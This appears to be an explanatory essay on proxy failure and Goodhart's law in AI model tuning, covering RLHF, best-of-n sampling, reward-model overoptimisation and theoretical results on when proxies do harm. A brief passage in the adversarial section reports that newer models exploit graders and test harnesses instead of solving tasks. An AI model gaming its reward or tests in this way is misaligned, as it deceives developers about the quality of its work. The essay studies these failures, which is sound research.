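# Proxy failure in model tuning: how a single objective without limits overshoots into harm

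## What is a proxy objective, and what does Goodhart's law say about it?

Proxy failure in model tuning occurs when developers adjust an AI model to score well on something they can measure, and the score stops tracking what they wanted. Developers want a chatbot to be helpful, or an image generator to give people the picture they had in mind. They can't measure either of these directly, so they measure something related, such as how often users press a thumbs-up button or which of two answers a paid reader prefers, and change the model until that number rises. This usually works for a while. But if they raise the number far enough, or if the change affects requests that nobody considered, the model can get worse at what the number was meant to measure.

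Economists ran into this problem in the 1970s and call it Goodhart's law. How it applies to an AI model depends on what developers do to the model and in what order.

### How developers tune a model

In pretraining, software adjusts a language model's many numerical parameters until the model predicts the next fragment of text well across an enormous body of writing. The pretrained model can continue almost any text plausibly, but it has no special tendency to answer questions, since a plausible continuation of one question is often another question. Tuning is everything developers do after pretraining to steer what the model produces.

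In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) follow a training method that OpenAI had used for an earlier model, InstructGPT. They start with pretrained models from the GPT-3 family. In the supervised stage, people write good answers to a range of prompts, and the model learns to imitate them.

Next comes the reward model. Labellers look at two answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer, and developers train a separate network to predict those choices. The network takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, $r$. The usual way to turn numbers into a predicted preference is

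$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

so that equal scores mean a coin flip and a lead of 2 points means that labellers should choose A about 88 per cent of the time. Only differences between scores matter. Adding 100 to every score changes nothing.

In the last stage, developers optimise against the reward model, commonly in one of two ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters over many rounds to make high-scoring answers more probable. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers, software keeps the one with the highest score, and the parameters don't change. No human reads the answers in either process, so the reward model's scores are the only check on quality unless developers collect fresh comparisons and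 retrain.

Developers can also steer a model without training it. They can write a standing instruction, often called a system prompt, that is placed before every conversation. They can also use prompt rewriting, which is useful for image generators. Software edits the user's request before the image model receives it, so "a dog" might become "a golden retriever on a lawn in afternoon light". Neither method raises a score round by round, but the quality being encouraged is still a target, because somebody saw too little of it in the outputs and wrote words to get more.

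It helps to have a measure of how far tuning has moved a model. The standard one is KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler), which compares the tuned model, $\pi$, with the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, meaning the model as it stood before the tuning in question. For a prompt $x$ and possible outputs $y$,

$$D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

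The divergence is the average, over the outputs that the tuned model writes, of the logarithm of the factor by which tuning has changed each output's probability. It is zero if nothing has changed and positive otherwise. Suppose a model has only two possible replies and the reference model gives each of them half the time. If the tuned model gives the first reply 90 per cent of the time, the divergence is $0.9 \log 1.8 + 0.1 \log 0.2$, or about 0.37 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms).

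For best-of-n sampling, the formula $\log n - (n-1)/n$ gives the divergence without using any probabilities. The divergence is 0.64 nats for the best of 4 drafts and about 5.9 for the best of 1,000. Gao and colleagues went as far as the best of 60,000, which is still only about 10 nats.

Developers often subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward to limit how far tuning moves the model. But KL measures the size of a change, not how harmful it is. Gao and colleagues point out that a model can increase KL by changing in ways that don't affect the reward, and that a small, targeted change can alter behaviour a great deal while adding little KL. They also found that reinforcement learning increases KL far more than best-of-n sampling does, so KL is a poor way to compare the two methods. Averaging over prompts can also hide large changes. If tuning moves the model by 5 nats on one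 request in a hundred and leaves the rest alone, the average is only 0.05 nats.

### Goals, proxies and limits

In an invented example, the developers of an image generator decide that its pictures look drab. Their true goal is pictures that users find attractive and that match the request, but they have no way to compute that. They can compute how saturated the colours are, so they tune the model to raise average saturation. Saturation is now the proxy objective, the measurable stand-in that tuning pushes up.

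At first the pictures improve, but then faces start to turn orange. This is overshoot, which means pursuing a proxy past the point where it serves the true goal, or in cases where it doesn't serve that goal at all. If a user asks for a charcoal sketch and gets a colourful one, that is overshoot of the second kind. The strength of the tuning matters little there, because colour had no value for that request.

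A limiting condition determines where the process stops or does not apply. It might be a cap on saturation, a rule that exempts any request that specifies its own palette, or a second score for faithfulness to the request that counterbalances the first. These conditions prevent different failures. A cap would prevent the orange faces, but the charcoal sketch would still come out in colour.

A reward model is a harder proxy to inspect than saturation, because nobody writes down what it measures. *Lecture 9* of Lambert's course on RLHF describes the reward model as a proxy for a proxy, since the network approximates the labellers' choices and those choices only partly capture what people value. Gao and colleagues likewise distinguish the gap between the reward model and the labels, which their experiments measure, from the gap between the labels and what people intended, which they leave out.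 The second gap arises, for instance, when a labeller picks an answer that merely looks right, and even a reward model that reproduced the labels perfectly would inherit it.

### What Goodhart said, and what others made of it

Charles Goodhart, a longtime Bank of England economist, remarked at a conference in Sydney in 1975 that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He was talking about monetary statistics. Central banks in the early 1970s wanted to hold down inflation but could not set it directly, so each targeted a measure of the money supply that had kept a stable relation to national income.

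*Goodhart's law* (2018), an unsigned first-person account reposted on a central-banking blog and apparently written by Goodhart himself, recalls that many of the relationships had broken down by 1975. The oil shock and the inflation of 1973–74 would explain some general loosening, but not why the breakdown looked worst, in most countries, for the particular measure the authorities had chosen to target. The account calls the original remark a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

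Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, insists that Goodhart was warning about real regularities, not spurious correlations as people sometimes think. These regularities depended on the institutions and policies in force while the data accumulated. In Steele's example, when wedding ring sales are unrestricted, sales in April predict weddings in June, and perhaps births a year or so later. But if a government restricted ring sales to slow population growth, couples would marry without rings or have children without marrying.

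The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its best-known wording in an article about audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" (Strathern 1997, *‘Improving ratings’*). Parker's glossary entry, *Goodhart’s Law*, cites page 308 of the article for the wording. Writers often misattribute the sentence. Some credit Goodhart, and Lambert's lecture credits Keith Hoskin, who had published a close forerunner in 1996 that Strathern drew on.

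Strathern's sentence is catchier than Goodhart's, and more absolute because it drops "tend to". I think Goodhart's version fits model tuning more exactly, because it is about a relationship that somebody observed under one set of conditions and then relied on under another. A reward model's accuracy is such a relationship. It holds for the kinds of answers that labellers compared, which came from the reference model or something close to it, but tuning changes which answers the tuned model writes. Neither version implies harm, since the relationship may collapse while performance on the goal stays the same.

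### Four ways for a score and a goal to part

"Goodhart's law" covers several different mechanisms. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four of them in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, but concede that their categories do not match what Goodhart originally discussed. They give every possible state of affairs a true value $G$ and a measured value $M$, and consider someone who cannot see $G$ and keeps only the states where $M$ is high. For a chatbot, each state is an answer and $M$ is its reward model score.

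Regressional failure comes from noise. Suppose the score is true quality plus an unrelated error, $M = G + Z$. A chatbot drafts sixteen answers to a question about getting red wine out of a tablecloth, and software keeps the top scorer. That draft is probably good. It is probably also lucky, in that it happens to contain some turn of phrase to which the reward model, having trained on slightly inconsistent labels, gives an undeserved bonus. If quality and error are independent and both follow a normal distribution, then

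$$E[G \mid M = m] = E[G] + (m - E[M])\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(G) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If quality and noise both average zero and have equal variances, the fraction is one half, so an answer that scores 3 has an expected quality of 1.5. If the noise variance is three times the quality variance, the fraction is one quarter, and the same score gives an expected quality of 0.75.

Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable for any inexact measure. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, add that someone who knows the fraction can avoid the disappointment by discounting the score. Discounting doesn't necessarily lead to a better answer, because it adds no information to the score.

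The fraction is also always positive, so a higher score still means higher expected quality, though the gain is smaller than the score suggests. Gao and colleagues conclude that regressional failure with normal noise, or with noise confined to a narrow band, can never make true quality fall. But El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that errors with long tails, where huge mistakes are rare but not negligible, can make optimisation counterproductive.

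Extremal failure can occur without noise, because the relation between score and goal holds in the range where people observed it but breaks down far outside that range. Gao and colleagues use answer length as an example. Suppose an answer of $L$ words has true quality $L - L^2/1000$, so that extra words help up to 500 and hurt after that. Suppose also that the labellers only compared answers of between 20 and 120 words. The curve is nearly straight in that range, and a simple reward model would fit a line to it.

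| Words in the answer | Reward model's score | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19.6 | 19.6 |
| 70 | 62.6 | 65.1 |
| 120 | 105.6 | 105.6 |
| 500 | 432.4 | 250.0 |
| 1,000 | 862.4 | 0.0 |

Within the labelled range, the line is never wrong by more than 2.5 points. At a thousand words, the answer gets the highest score in the table but is worthless. These numbers are invented, but Gao and colleagues mention a similar pattern in other experiments with the InstructGPT set-up, where optimised models wrote very long answers when a short one would have been better.

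Manheim and Garrabrant call this version model insufficiency, because a richer model of the same relationship would have caught the bend. They distinguish it from a change in regime, where the relationship itself is different on the far side of some boundary:

$$G = \begin{cases} M + x & \text{if } M \le a \\ M + y & \text{if } M > a \end{cases}$$

Their example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design range. Something similar could happen in tuning. Labellers might compare answers with up to three references to published work, all of them real, and rightly prefer answers with more. If tuning then pushes the count to ten but the model has only four relevant works to cite, it makes up the other six. More references are evidence of a well-founded answer only until the count passes four, after which they are evidence of invention. Fitting the labellers' comparisons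 more carefully would not have revealed this, because none of the answers had more than three references.

Causal failure arises when the score and the goal move together without the one producing the other. Length serves again, with a different story behind it. Suppose that length never helps in itself. Informative answers are better, and informative answers also tend to run longer:

length ← informativeness → quality

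A reward model trained on answers whose length correlates with quality will reward length, which is a valid predictor of quality as long as nobody manipulates it. Suppose that quality equals informativeness, and that length equals informativeness plus an independent style term, where both variables average zero and have equal variance. An answer observed to have length $l$ then has expected quality $l/2$, but one padded to length $l$ has expected quality zero, whatever $l$ is. Steele's wedding rings example has the same structure, as does Demski and Garrabrant's example of carrying an umbrella to make it rain.

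The two papers that use these terms define causal failure differently. Gao and colleagues count the length example as causal failure whenever optimisation selects on length, and expect it to look much like regressional failure in their data. Manheim and Garrabrant call a failure causal only when someone intervenes on the system, and class mere selection on a correlate as regressional or extremal. Their stricter definition helps distinguish two tuning methods. Best-of-n sampling chooses among drafts that the reference model wrote anyway, and the longer drafts do tend to contain more information. Reinforcement learning changes how the model writes, so the model can learn to restate the question and close with a summary, which adds length but no information. That would suggest more padding from reinforcement learning than from best-of-n at the same score, though this is an inference from the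 definitions and not a measured result.

Adversarial failure involves an agent with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant name one version after the (possibly legendary) bounty on cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras. In this version, a regulator offers the agent an incentive, so the agent's goal becomes its old goal plus the regulator's measure, $G_A' = G_A + M$. The agent then looks for an easy way to increase $M$ that the regulator overlooked. For example, a developer might pay labellers a bonus for agreeing with the majority. The labellers would soon notice that they can agree with the majority most of the time by choosing the longer answer without reading it. The reward model trained on these labels would then measure length, even though the labels look consistent to the developer.

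Goodhart himself has studied a case of this kind. In *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) analyze people who alter their own data, at a cost, because a prediction model will judge them. When the cost grows with the square of the alteration, the resulting bias is proportional to the sum of the squared weights in the model. This is because, if a feature has weight $\beta$ and shifting it by $\delta$ costs $\delta^2/2$, the best shift is $\delta = \beta$, which inflates the prediction by $\beta^2$. Doubling the weight on a feature therefore quadruples the inflation through it.

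The agent might also be the model being tuned. Gao and colleagues did not expect their models, from 2022 and earlier, to be able to manipulate a reward model, but warned that later ones might. Lambert describes newer systems that exploit graders and test harnesses instead of solving the task. It is less clear whether this requires anything like intent. Demski and Garrabrant observe that a large enough space of possibilities is bound to contain some that amount to adversarial strategies, so an optimiser can find one without anyone or anything intending to deceive.

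### Overshoot without intent

Regressional, extremal and causal failure can all happen without an adversary, but they are not equally dangerous. When the noise is well behaved, regressional failure only wastes effort, because further optimization of the proxy always improves the true goal a little. Causal failure leads to overshoot once optimizing the proxy does harm of its own, as padding an answer does to a reader in a hurry. Extremal failure can turn a gain into a loss by itself. Gao and colleagues expect it to be the main reason why true quality in their experiments first rose and then fell, though this is their interpretation of the curves and they did not isolate the mechanism.

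Extremal failure is also the hardest kind to foresee, apart from failure caused by adversaries. Developers can estimate regressional failure in advance by giving the same pair of answers to several labellers and counting how often they disagree. They can test for causal failure by padding an answer by hand and checking whether the score rises even though readers don't find the answer better. They have no such routine check for extremal failure, because the evidence lies in outputs that the model does not yet produce. The reward model in the table would pass any test on held-out answers of 20 to 120 words, and ten times as many labels from that range would only make developers more confident in the line.

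Lambert distinguishes overoptimisation from ordinary overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples and badly on fresh ones of the same kind. An overoptimised language model also gets high scores from the reward model on fresh prompts, but the scoring is faulty. The distinction is right for the language model, but the reward model has itself failed to generalise to answers unlike those it trained on.

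Demski and Garrabrant stress that a proxy may show no sign of breaking down under weak optimisation and then fail "with little or no warning" under strong optimisation. They expect the four variants to appear roughly in order as the pressure rises, with regressional failure first, then causal, then extremal and finally adversarial, which they think is even harder to observe early. A developer who has dealt with noisy labels may therefore have dealt only with regressional failure. They also see no easy way to solve the problem through better foresight. A developer could try to assign probabilities to everything that might go wrong at the extremes, but the optimiser will then select whatever looks good by those probabilities, including the cases where they are wrong.

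Standing instructions and prompt rewriting don't quite fit this picture. Nobody increases the pressure step by step, so there is no curve that shows quality levelling off. Instead, the unfamiliar cases come from users' requests. A developer who writes "use rich, vivid colour" and tries it on two hundred landscapes and birthday cakes will see every image improve, but the instruction will apply just as strongly when someone first asks for a charcoal sketch.

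## When does pursuing a proxy do harm, and not merely stop helping?

If a proxy merely stops helping, a developer who keeps optimizing for it wastes some computing power and ends up with a model about as good as before. Researchers have worked out two ways that pursuing a proxy can instead lower true quality while raising the score. The proxy may leave out something valuable that competes with what it measures, or it may measure the right thing but with occasional errors large enough to determine which outputs score highest.

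### Leaving something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world by a list of attributes, $s = (s_1, \dots, s_L)$. People's true goal is a function $U(s)$ that increases with every attribute. Resources are limited, so only states with $C(s) \le 0$ are feasible, where $C$ also increases with every attribute. Each attribute has a minimum value $b_i$. The proxy is an increasing function of some but not all of the attributes. An optimiser changes the state bit by bit, staying within the feasible region, until the proxy is as high as it can get.

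Pursuing a proxy does harm when it uses up something another goal also needs. Harmlessness and helpfulness compete for training effort, and they conflict over whether to give an ambiguous request the benefit of the doubt, so a developer can't keep raising one indefinitely without reducing the other.

Suppose a developer has ten units of effort to divide between harmlessness, $a$, and helpfulness, $b$, so that $a + b = 10$. The true value of the model is $\sqrt{a} + \sqrt{b}$, so each extra unit of either is worth less than the one before. The developer can measure only harmlessness, so the proxy is $a$.

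| Harmlessness (the proxy) | Helpfulness | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

Moving from 2 to 5 improves the model by 0.23. By 8 that gain is gone, and at 10 the model is much worse than it was at the start. The last unit alone makes the model worse by 0.84, more than three times what the first three units gained, because it removes the last of its helpfulness. Yet the proxy, harmlessness, rises by exactly one with every unit of effort, both before and after 5, so a developer who watched only harmlessness would see steady progress all the way to 10.

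Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explain why the proxy works at first with a measure they call sensitivity, which is the value of a little more of an attribute divided by the resources needed to produce it. At the starting point, the sensitivity of harmlessness is 0.35 and that of helpfulness is 0.18, so effort is better directed at harmlessness. The two are equal at 5, and after that helpfulness has the higher sensitivity. They prove that if the proxy consists of the most sensitive attributes and the optimiser doesn't waste resources, small enough gains in the proxy also increase true value. A proxy that suits the reference model can therefore be a bad choice for the model that tuning produces.

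### The theorem and its conditions

If optimisation of the proxy settles at some state, every attribute that the proxy omits is at its minimum in that state. If one of them were above its minimum, the optimiser could reduce it slightly without lowering the proxy, and use the freed resource to increase an attribute that the proxy counts. That would raise the proxy, so the optimisation would not have settled.

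This isn't necessarily harmful, since the omitted attributes may matter little or have high minimum values. The main theorem therefore also requires that, for every level $u$, the feasible states with true value of at least $u$ form a compact set, meaning one that includes its own boundary and doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction. Loosely, if you keep changing the world in one direction, you eventually reach a state that is either infeasible or has true value below $u$.

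This condition is necessary and sufficient for the following result. For any level $u$, any continuous increasing proxy that omits something, and any attribute it omits, full optimisation of the proxy takes true value to $u$ or below if the floor of that attribute is low enough.

Among the feasible states worth at least $u$, one has the highest proxy score, because a continuous function on a compact set has a maximum. The proof then makes the same trade as before, lowering the omitted attribute in that state and using the freed resources to raise a counted one. If the floor permits this, the new state has a higher proxy score than any state worth $u$ or more. Every state that scores at least as high as the new one is therefore worth less than $u$, including the state an optimiser reaches when it maximises the proxy.

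Diminishing returns are one way to satisfy the condition. It holds if true value and cost are both sums of separate terms, one for each attribute, if true value's sensitivity to each attribute falls towards zero as that attribute grows, and if the marginal cost of every attribute stays above some fixed positive amount.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the theorem with a system that recommends content. True value is the sum of ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy because these are easier to measure. As the simulated system optimises the proxy, true value rises, levels off and then falls quickly. The same eventually happens with every other pair of attributes. If no attribute can fall below zero, the highest possible total is 20,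 with 5 of each attribute, while fully optimising any two gives a total of 14.1.

### Is the condition the right one?

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, forthcoming in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*, Neth accepts the theorem but gives two reasons for thinking that compactness doesn't explain when proxies do harm.

One is that the compactness condition is too weak. In his example, the true goal is happiness plus beauty, $x + y$, with a budget of $2^x + 2^y \le 20$ and floors at zero, and the proxy is happiness alone. Full optimisation pushes beauty down to its floor, which prevents further loss, and ends at a true value of about 4.25. That is a loss if the world started with 3 of each, for a total of 6, but a small gain if it started with 2 of each, for a total of 4. The compactness condition holds in both cases, so it can't explain the difference.

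This fairly describes where the theorem applies, but it isn't an error in the theorem, since Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell state the requirement about floors. They show that a proxy would do unlimited damage if some omitted attribute could fall far enough, but they don't establish whether one can.

Neth also objects that compactness is too strong, because it excludes every true goal that has a worst possible value. If nothing can be worse than −5, then every state is worth at least −5, and the feasible ones are unbounded. Yet proxies still do harm in such cases. Neth uses an S-shaped curve to map the total $x + y$ into the range between 0 and 1, which doesn't change the ranking of states. Optimising happiness still leads to the same bad state, but the compactness condition no longer holds.

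This objection succeeds, at least against compactness as a general account of harm. The theorem is about losses without limit, which can't occur when a goal has a worst value, so the condition makes sense there. But most tuned models don't fail in that way. A chatbot that refuses every request is useless to someone who wants a recipe converted to grams, and its usefulness can hardly fall further. The harmlessness example falls outside the theorem for the same reason. Effort can't go below zero, so true value never drops below 3.16, but a fall from 4.24 to 3.16 is still a bad result.

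Neth proposes a different condition, which he calls Actual Balance. It holds when some omitted attribute is currently above its floor and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the current one. Full optimisation drives omitted attributes to their floors, so under this condition it must end in a worse state than it started in. The harmlessness example meets the condition, because a model with no helpfulness is worth at most 3.16 and the reference model is worth 4.24.

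The answer would change if the reference model were worse. Suppose it has 2 units of each attribute and 6 units of effort are unused. Its value is 2.83, and even the most one-sided tuning raises that to 3.16. Some versions along the way were much better, but a developer who compared only the first and last would call the tuning a success.

Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion, but people can judge whether it holds. They only need to say whether a model with none of the omitted quality would be worse than the one they have, without putting numbers on true value. That question is easy to answer for helpfulness. But neither condition shows where the peak is or how fast true value falls after it, because both concern what happens when optimisation runs to the end. Neth says explicitly that short-run results would need further assumptions about the path optimisation takes.

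### When errors pick the winner

A proxy that leaves nothing out can still do harm if it is inaccurate in the wrong way. El-Mhamdi and Hoang write the measure as the goal plus a discrepancy,

$$M = G + \xi$$

and ask what happens to $G$ among the options with the highest $M$. In most of their results the discrepancy is independent of the goal, so good and bad options are equally prone to error. They keep the top fraction $\alpha$ of options and let $\alpha$ shrink. Best-of-n sampling is roughly this process with $\alpha = 1/n$.

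The outcome depends on how quickly large errors become rare. Suppose an answer's score is the sum of its quality and its error, which are independent standard normal variables, and it scores 6. It might have quality 3 and error 3, or quality 0 and error 6. The even split is about 8,100 times as probable, because one huge value from a normal distribution is much rarer than two moderately large ones together. As in regressional failure, the top-scoring answer benefits from error but is also good.

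Now suppose that the probability density of an error falls only as the fourth power of its size. An error of 6 is then 16 times rarer than an error of 3, while quality of 3 is still 90 times rarer than quality of 0. An answer with quality of 0 and an error of 6 is therefore between five and six times as probable as one with 3 of each, so the top-scoring answer probably owes its score to error rather than quality.

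The effect is weak when errors are normally distributed, because the correlation between score and quality among the top options falls towards zero extremely slowly. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that the correlation remains useful until the selected fraction falls to about $e^{-1/(2\varepsilon^2)}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the standard deviation of the error divided by that of the goal. For $\varepsilon = 0.2$, that is about four options in a million.

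Heavy-tailed errors can turn the correlation negative. Suppose that quality lies between 0 and 1 and that the error follows a power law, with density proportional to $x^{-\beta}$. Among the errors that exceed some large value $x$, the average excess is $x/(\beta - 2)$, so it grows with $x$. The average score of an option with quality $g$ that clears a high bar $m$ is therefore

$$E[M \mid M \ge m,\, G = g] = m + \frac{m - g}{\beta - 2}$$

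which is lower for better options. With $\beta = 5$ and a bar of 10, worthless answers that clear the bar have an average score of 13.3, and perfect ones have an average score of 13.0. The worthless answers needed a bigger error to get over the bar at all, and with a power law a bigger required error also means a bigger expected surplus. With exponential errors the surplus is the same for everyone, so the correlation is zero and quality levels off. With normal errors the surplus shrinks as the required error grows, and the better answers stay ahead.

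In the power-law case, expected quality rises as selection gets stricter, then drops sharply and returns to the average of the unselected pool. It can't fall below that average as long as errors are independent of quality, because a better option is then at least as likely to be selected as a worse one, so the selected options can't be worse on average than the pool. Optimising past the peak is harmful compared with stopping there, but it can only undo earlier gains.

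Selecting harder on a proxy can start to reverse the gains early. For a bounded goal with power-law error, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that selecting a fraction smaller than about $\varepsilon$ can be counterproductive. If score and goal have a correlation of 0.9, a developer should keep at least about half of the options. At 0.99 the limit is 14 per cent, or roughly the best of seven drafts. To select the top 1 per cent safely, the correlation would have to be 0.99995. These figures assume that the goal is bounded. When El-Mhamdi and Hoang also gave the goal a power-law tail, but a thinner one than the error's, the decline started only at around one option in four million, with $\varepsilon$ at 1/256. If the goal has the heavier tail, the highest scores belong to the best options and the problem disappears.

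### Errors that depend on quality

Real errors are unlikely to be independent of quality. A reward model might score dull, correct answers about right and usually give fabricated ones low scores, but occasionally give a fabricated answer an enormous score. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a similar case, in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of quality, but its tail is thickest where quality is worst. As selection gets stricter, expected quality falls without limit. Checking the average error and its spread on good and bad answers would not reveal the problem.

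They also simulate a recommender whose designers underestimate how far users' tastes drift towards what they are shown. Estimated and true satisfaction correlate at 0.8 across 100,000 versions of the algorithm. The version with the highest estimated satisfaction (61,099) has a true satisfaction of 986, while the highest true satisfaction of any version is 56,539. They present this as a suggestive toy example, not as evidence about real recommenders.

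In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop the independence assumption and analyse two kinds of dependence. They classify the outcomes by what happens as the score threshold rises.

| Regime | Correlation of score and goal among top scorers | Expected goal |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | Stays positive | Rises to its maximum |
| Benign | Falls to zero | Still rises to its maximum |
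| Weak | Not part of the definition | Stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | Not part of the definition | Falls to its minimum |

In El-Mhamdi's earlier paper with Hoang, "strong" meant that more optimisation was harmful. But under the newer definitions, a goal that peaks and then falls back to its average counts as "weak".

When goal and discrepancy are jointly normal, dependence changes the size of the effect but not its kind. For a high bar $m$,

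$$E[G \mid M > m] \approx \frac{\mathrm{Var}(G) + \mathrm{Cov}(G, \xi)}{\mathrm{Var}(G) + \mathrm{Var}(\xi) + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(G, \xi)}\; m$$

so the goal keeps rising with the bar while the correlation dies away. This is the benign regime. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that the goal varies more than the discrepancy, and the assumption matters. Without it, a strongly negative covariance could make the numerator negative, and a higher score would mean a worse result from the first step. A developer would probably notice a proxy as bad as that before using it.

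Their other case has a light-tailed goal and a heavy-tailed discrepancy, linked so that large errors go with low values of the goal. Optimisation then drives the goal below its starting point to its minimum, which is the strong regime. The decline is faster when the error's tail is lighter. Once the threshold is high, doubling it cuts the expected goal to a quarter if the tail exponent is 3, and to a sixteenth if it is 5, which is the lighter tail. A lighter tail is always better when errors are independent of the goal. Here the link between the two also matters, so a developer who knew only how heavy the tail was could draw the wrong conclusion.

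### The comparison with overfitting

Overfitting produces a similar rise and fall. A model's accuracy on unseen data improves for a while and may then get worse, even as its accuracy on the training set keeps rising. Lambert distinguishes this from overoptimisation, but El-Mhamdi and Hoang regard overfitting as an instance of Goodhart's law, with accuracy on the training set as the measure and accuracy on unseen data as the goal.

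One well-known remedy for overfitting is to set some examples aside, test the model on them during training, and stop when the results get worse. This works because the examples set aside are samples of the goal itself. A developer who tunes against a reward model has such samples only if people provide new judgements.

Making the model much bigger is a more surprising remedy for overfitting. As the model grows, error on unseen data sometimes falls, rises and then falls again, a pattern called double descent, and very large networks often do best of all. There is no reason to expect this to help when the proxy omits something, because a more powerful optimiser would only reach $a = 10$ sooner.

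In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study an agent that knows its environment well and maximises a fixed proxy that scores outcomes. They prove that, under their conditions, random or simple behaviour is safe and catastrophe results from the agent's competence. To make the proxy safe for a very capable agent, its designer would have to supply an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still yields something valuable, so the best level of capability in this model is also below the maximum. The setting is quite different from a chatbot that answers one question at a time, and Marklund and colleagues point out that most known examples of agents exploiting a flawed reward are benign.

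### What a developer would have to know

To find the peak in the harmlessness example, a developer needs to know that helpfulness matters, that it draws on the same effort as harmlessness, and how to weigh the two against each other. A developer who knew all that could have included helpfulness in the proxy. The harm is likely to come from losing qualities that nobody thought of or could measure.

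The results about errors require knowing even more, including the tails of both the goal and the discrepancy and how the two depend on each other. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that developers can't know any of this in advance because they can't write down the true goal. They conclude that nobody can locate the breaking point beforehand and that harmful over-optimisation is a plausible default for general-purpose models. The first conclusion seems right. The second is weaker, because they reason that the discrepancy can grow in any of the many directions the proxy leaves unconstrained but offer no measurement of how often it does.

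The few measurements that exist are more reassuring. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examined the tails of reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed error, though it warns that future sources of reward may differ. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) also reports that common open-source reward models often look light-tailed, and its experiments had to add heavy tails artificially. But that observation covers only prompts like those the reward models were trained on, and tuned models also receive other kinds.

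A light-tailed score does not show that optimisation is safe. El-Mhamdi and Hoang note that a score can have no long tail even when the goal and the discrepancy between score and goal both do. For example, if an enormously harmful answer gets an ordinary score of 2, the error is enormous, but a chart of the scores would not reveal it. The shape of the tail may also vary from request to request, as *Best-of-Tails* (2026) assumes in its model of best-of-n sampling and related methods. If so, a developer could test a reward model on a thousand ordinary prompts and find a level of optimisation that is safe for all of them but too high for the next prompt.

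## How far can tuning go before quality falls?

To find the peak, researchers have to measure true quality at many points during tuning. Human judgement, the obvious measure, is expensive because the differences between stages are often small, so each stage would need many comparisons. Gao and colleagues avoided this cost by using a reward model in place of human judges. Their 2022 experiments are still the starting point for work on overoptimisation, the stage of training in which the proxy score keeps rising while true quality falls.

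### A reward model in place of people

The stand-in, which Gao and colleagues call the gold model, is the 6-billion-parameter reward model OpenAI had built for InstructGPT. A language model wrote pairs of answers, and the gold model marked the answer it scored higher as the preferred one. Gao and colleagues held back a tenth of the resulting 100,000 comparisons for testing and used the rest to train the proxies, which were smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against one proxy at a time and scored its answers with both the proxy and the gold model.

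The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose, flattened and fell. Two formulas fit the gold score well. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model,

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $R$ is the average gain in gold score, in standard deviations. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Roughly, $\alpha$ is how fast quality rises at first and $\beta$ is how fast the gains erode.

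Suppose $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$ for best-of-n sampling. These values are invented, but the KL column is calculated from the formula $\log n - (n-1)/n$.

| Drafts per prompt (n) | KL (nats) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Most of the gain comes from the first ten drafts, and any n between 50 and 500 gives a score within about 0.02 of the best. A developer would lose the whole gain only at $d = 4$, which takes about 24 million drafts per prompt. With a worse proxy, the score peaks lower and after fewer drafts. The peak is at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and has height $\alpha^2/4\beta$, so doubling $\beta$ to 0.5 halves the best possible score and moves the peak from 147 drafts to about six.

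The formula for reinforcement learning peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance, whereas the one for best-of-n returns to zero at twice the distance of its peak. The decline is therefore more drawn out in reinforcement learning, but it is also easier to reach. Each extra nat of KL in best-of-n sampling multiplies the number of drafts by about 2.7, which soon becomes impractical. In reinforcement learning, the developer only has to leave the training running, and KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Lambert estimates that the reinforcement learning experiments used about ten times as much KL as best-of-n. The two methods look much more alike when compared at equal proxy scores instead of equal KL, and reinforcement learning reaches a slightly higher peak.

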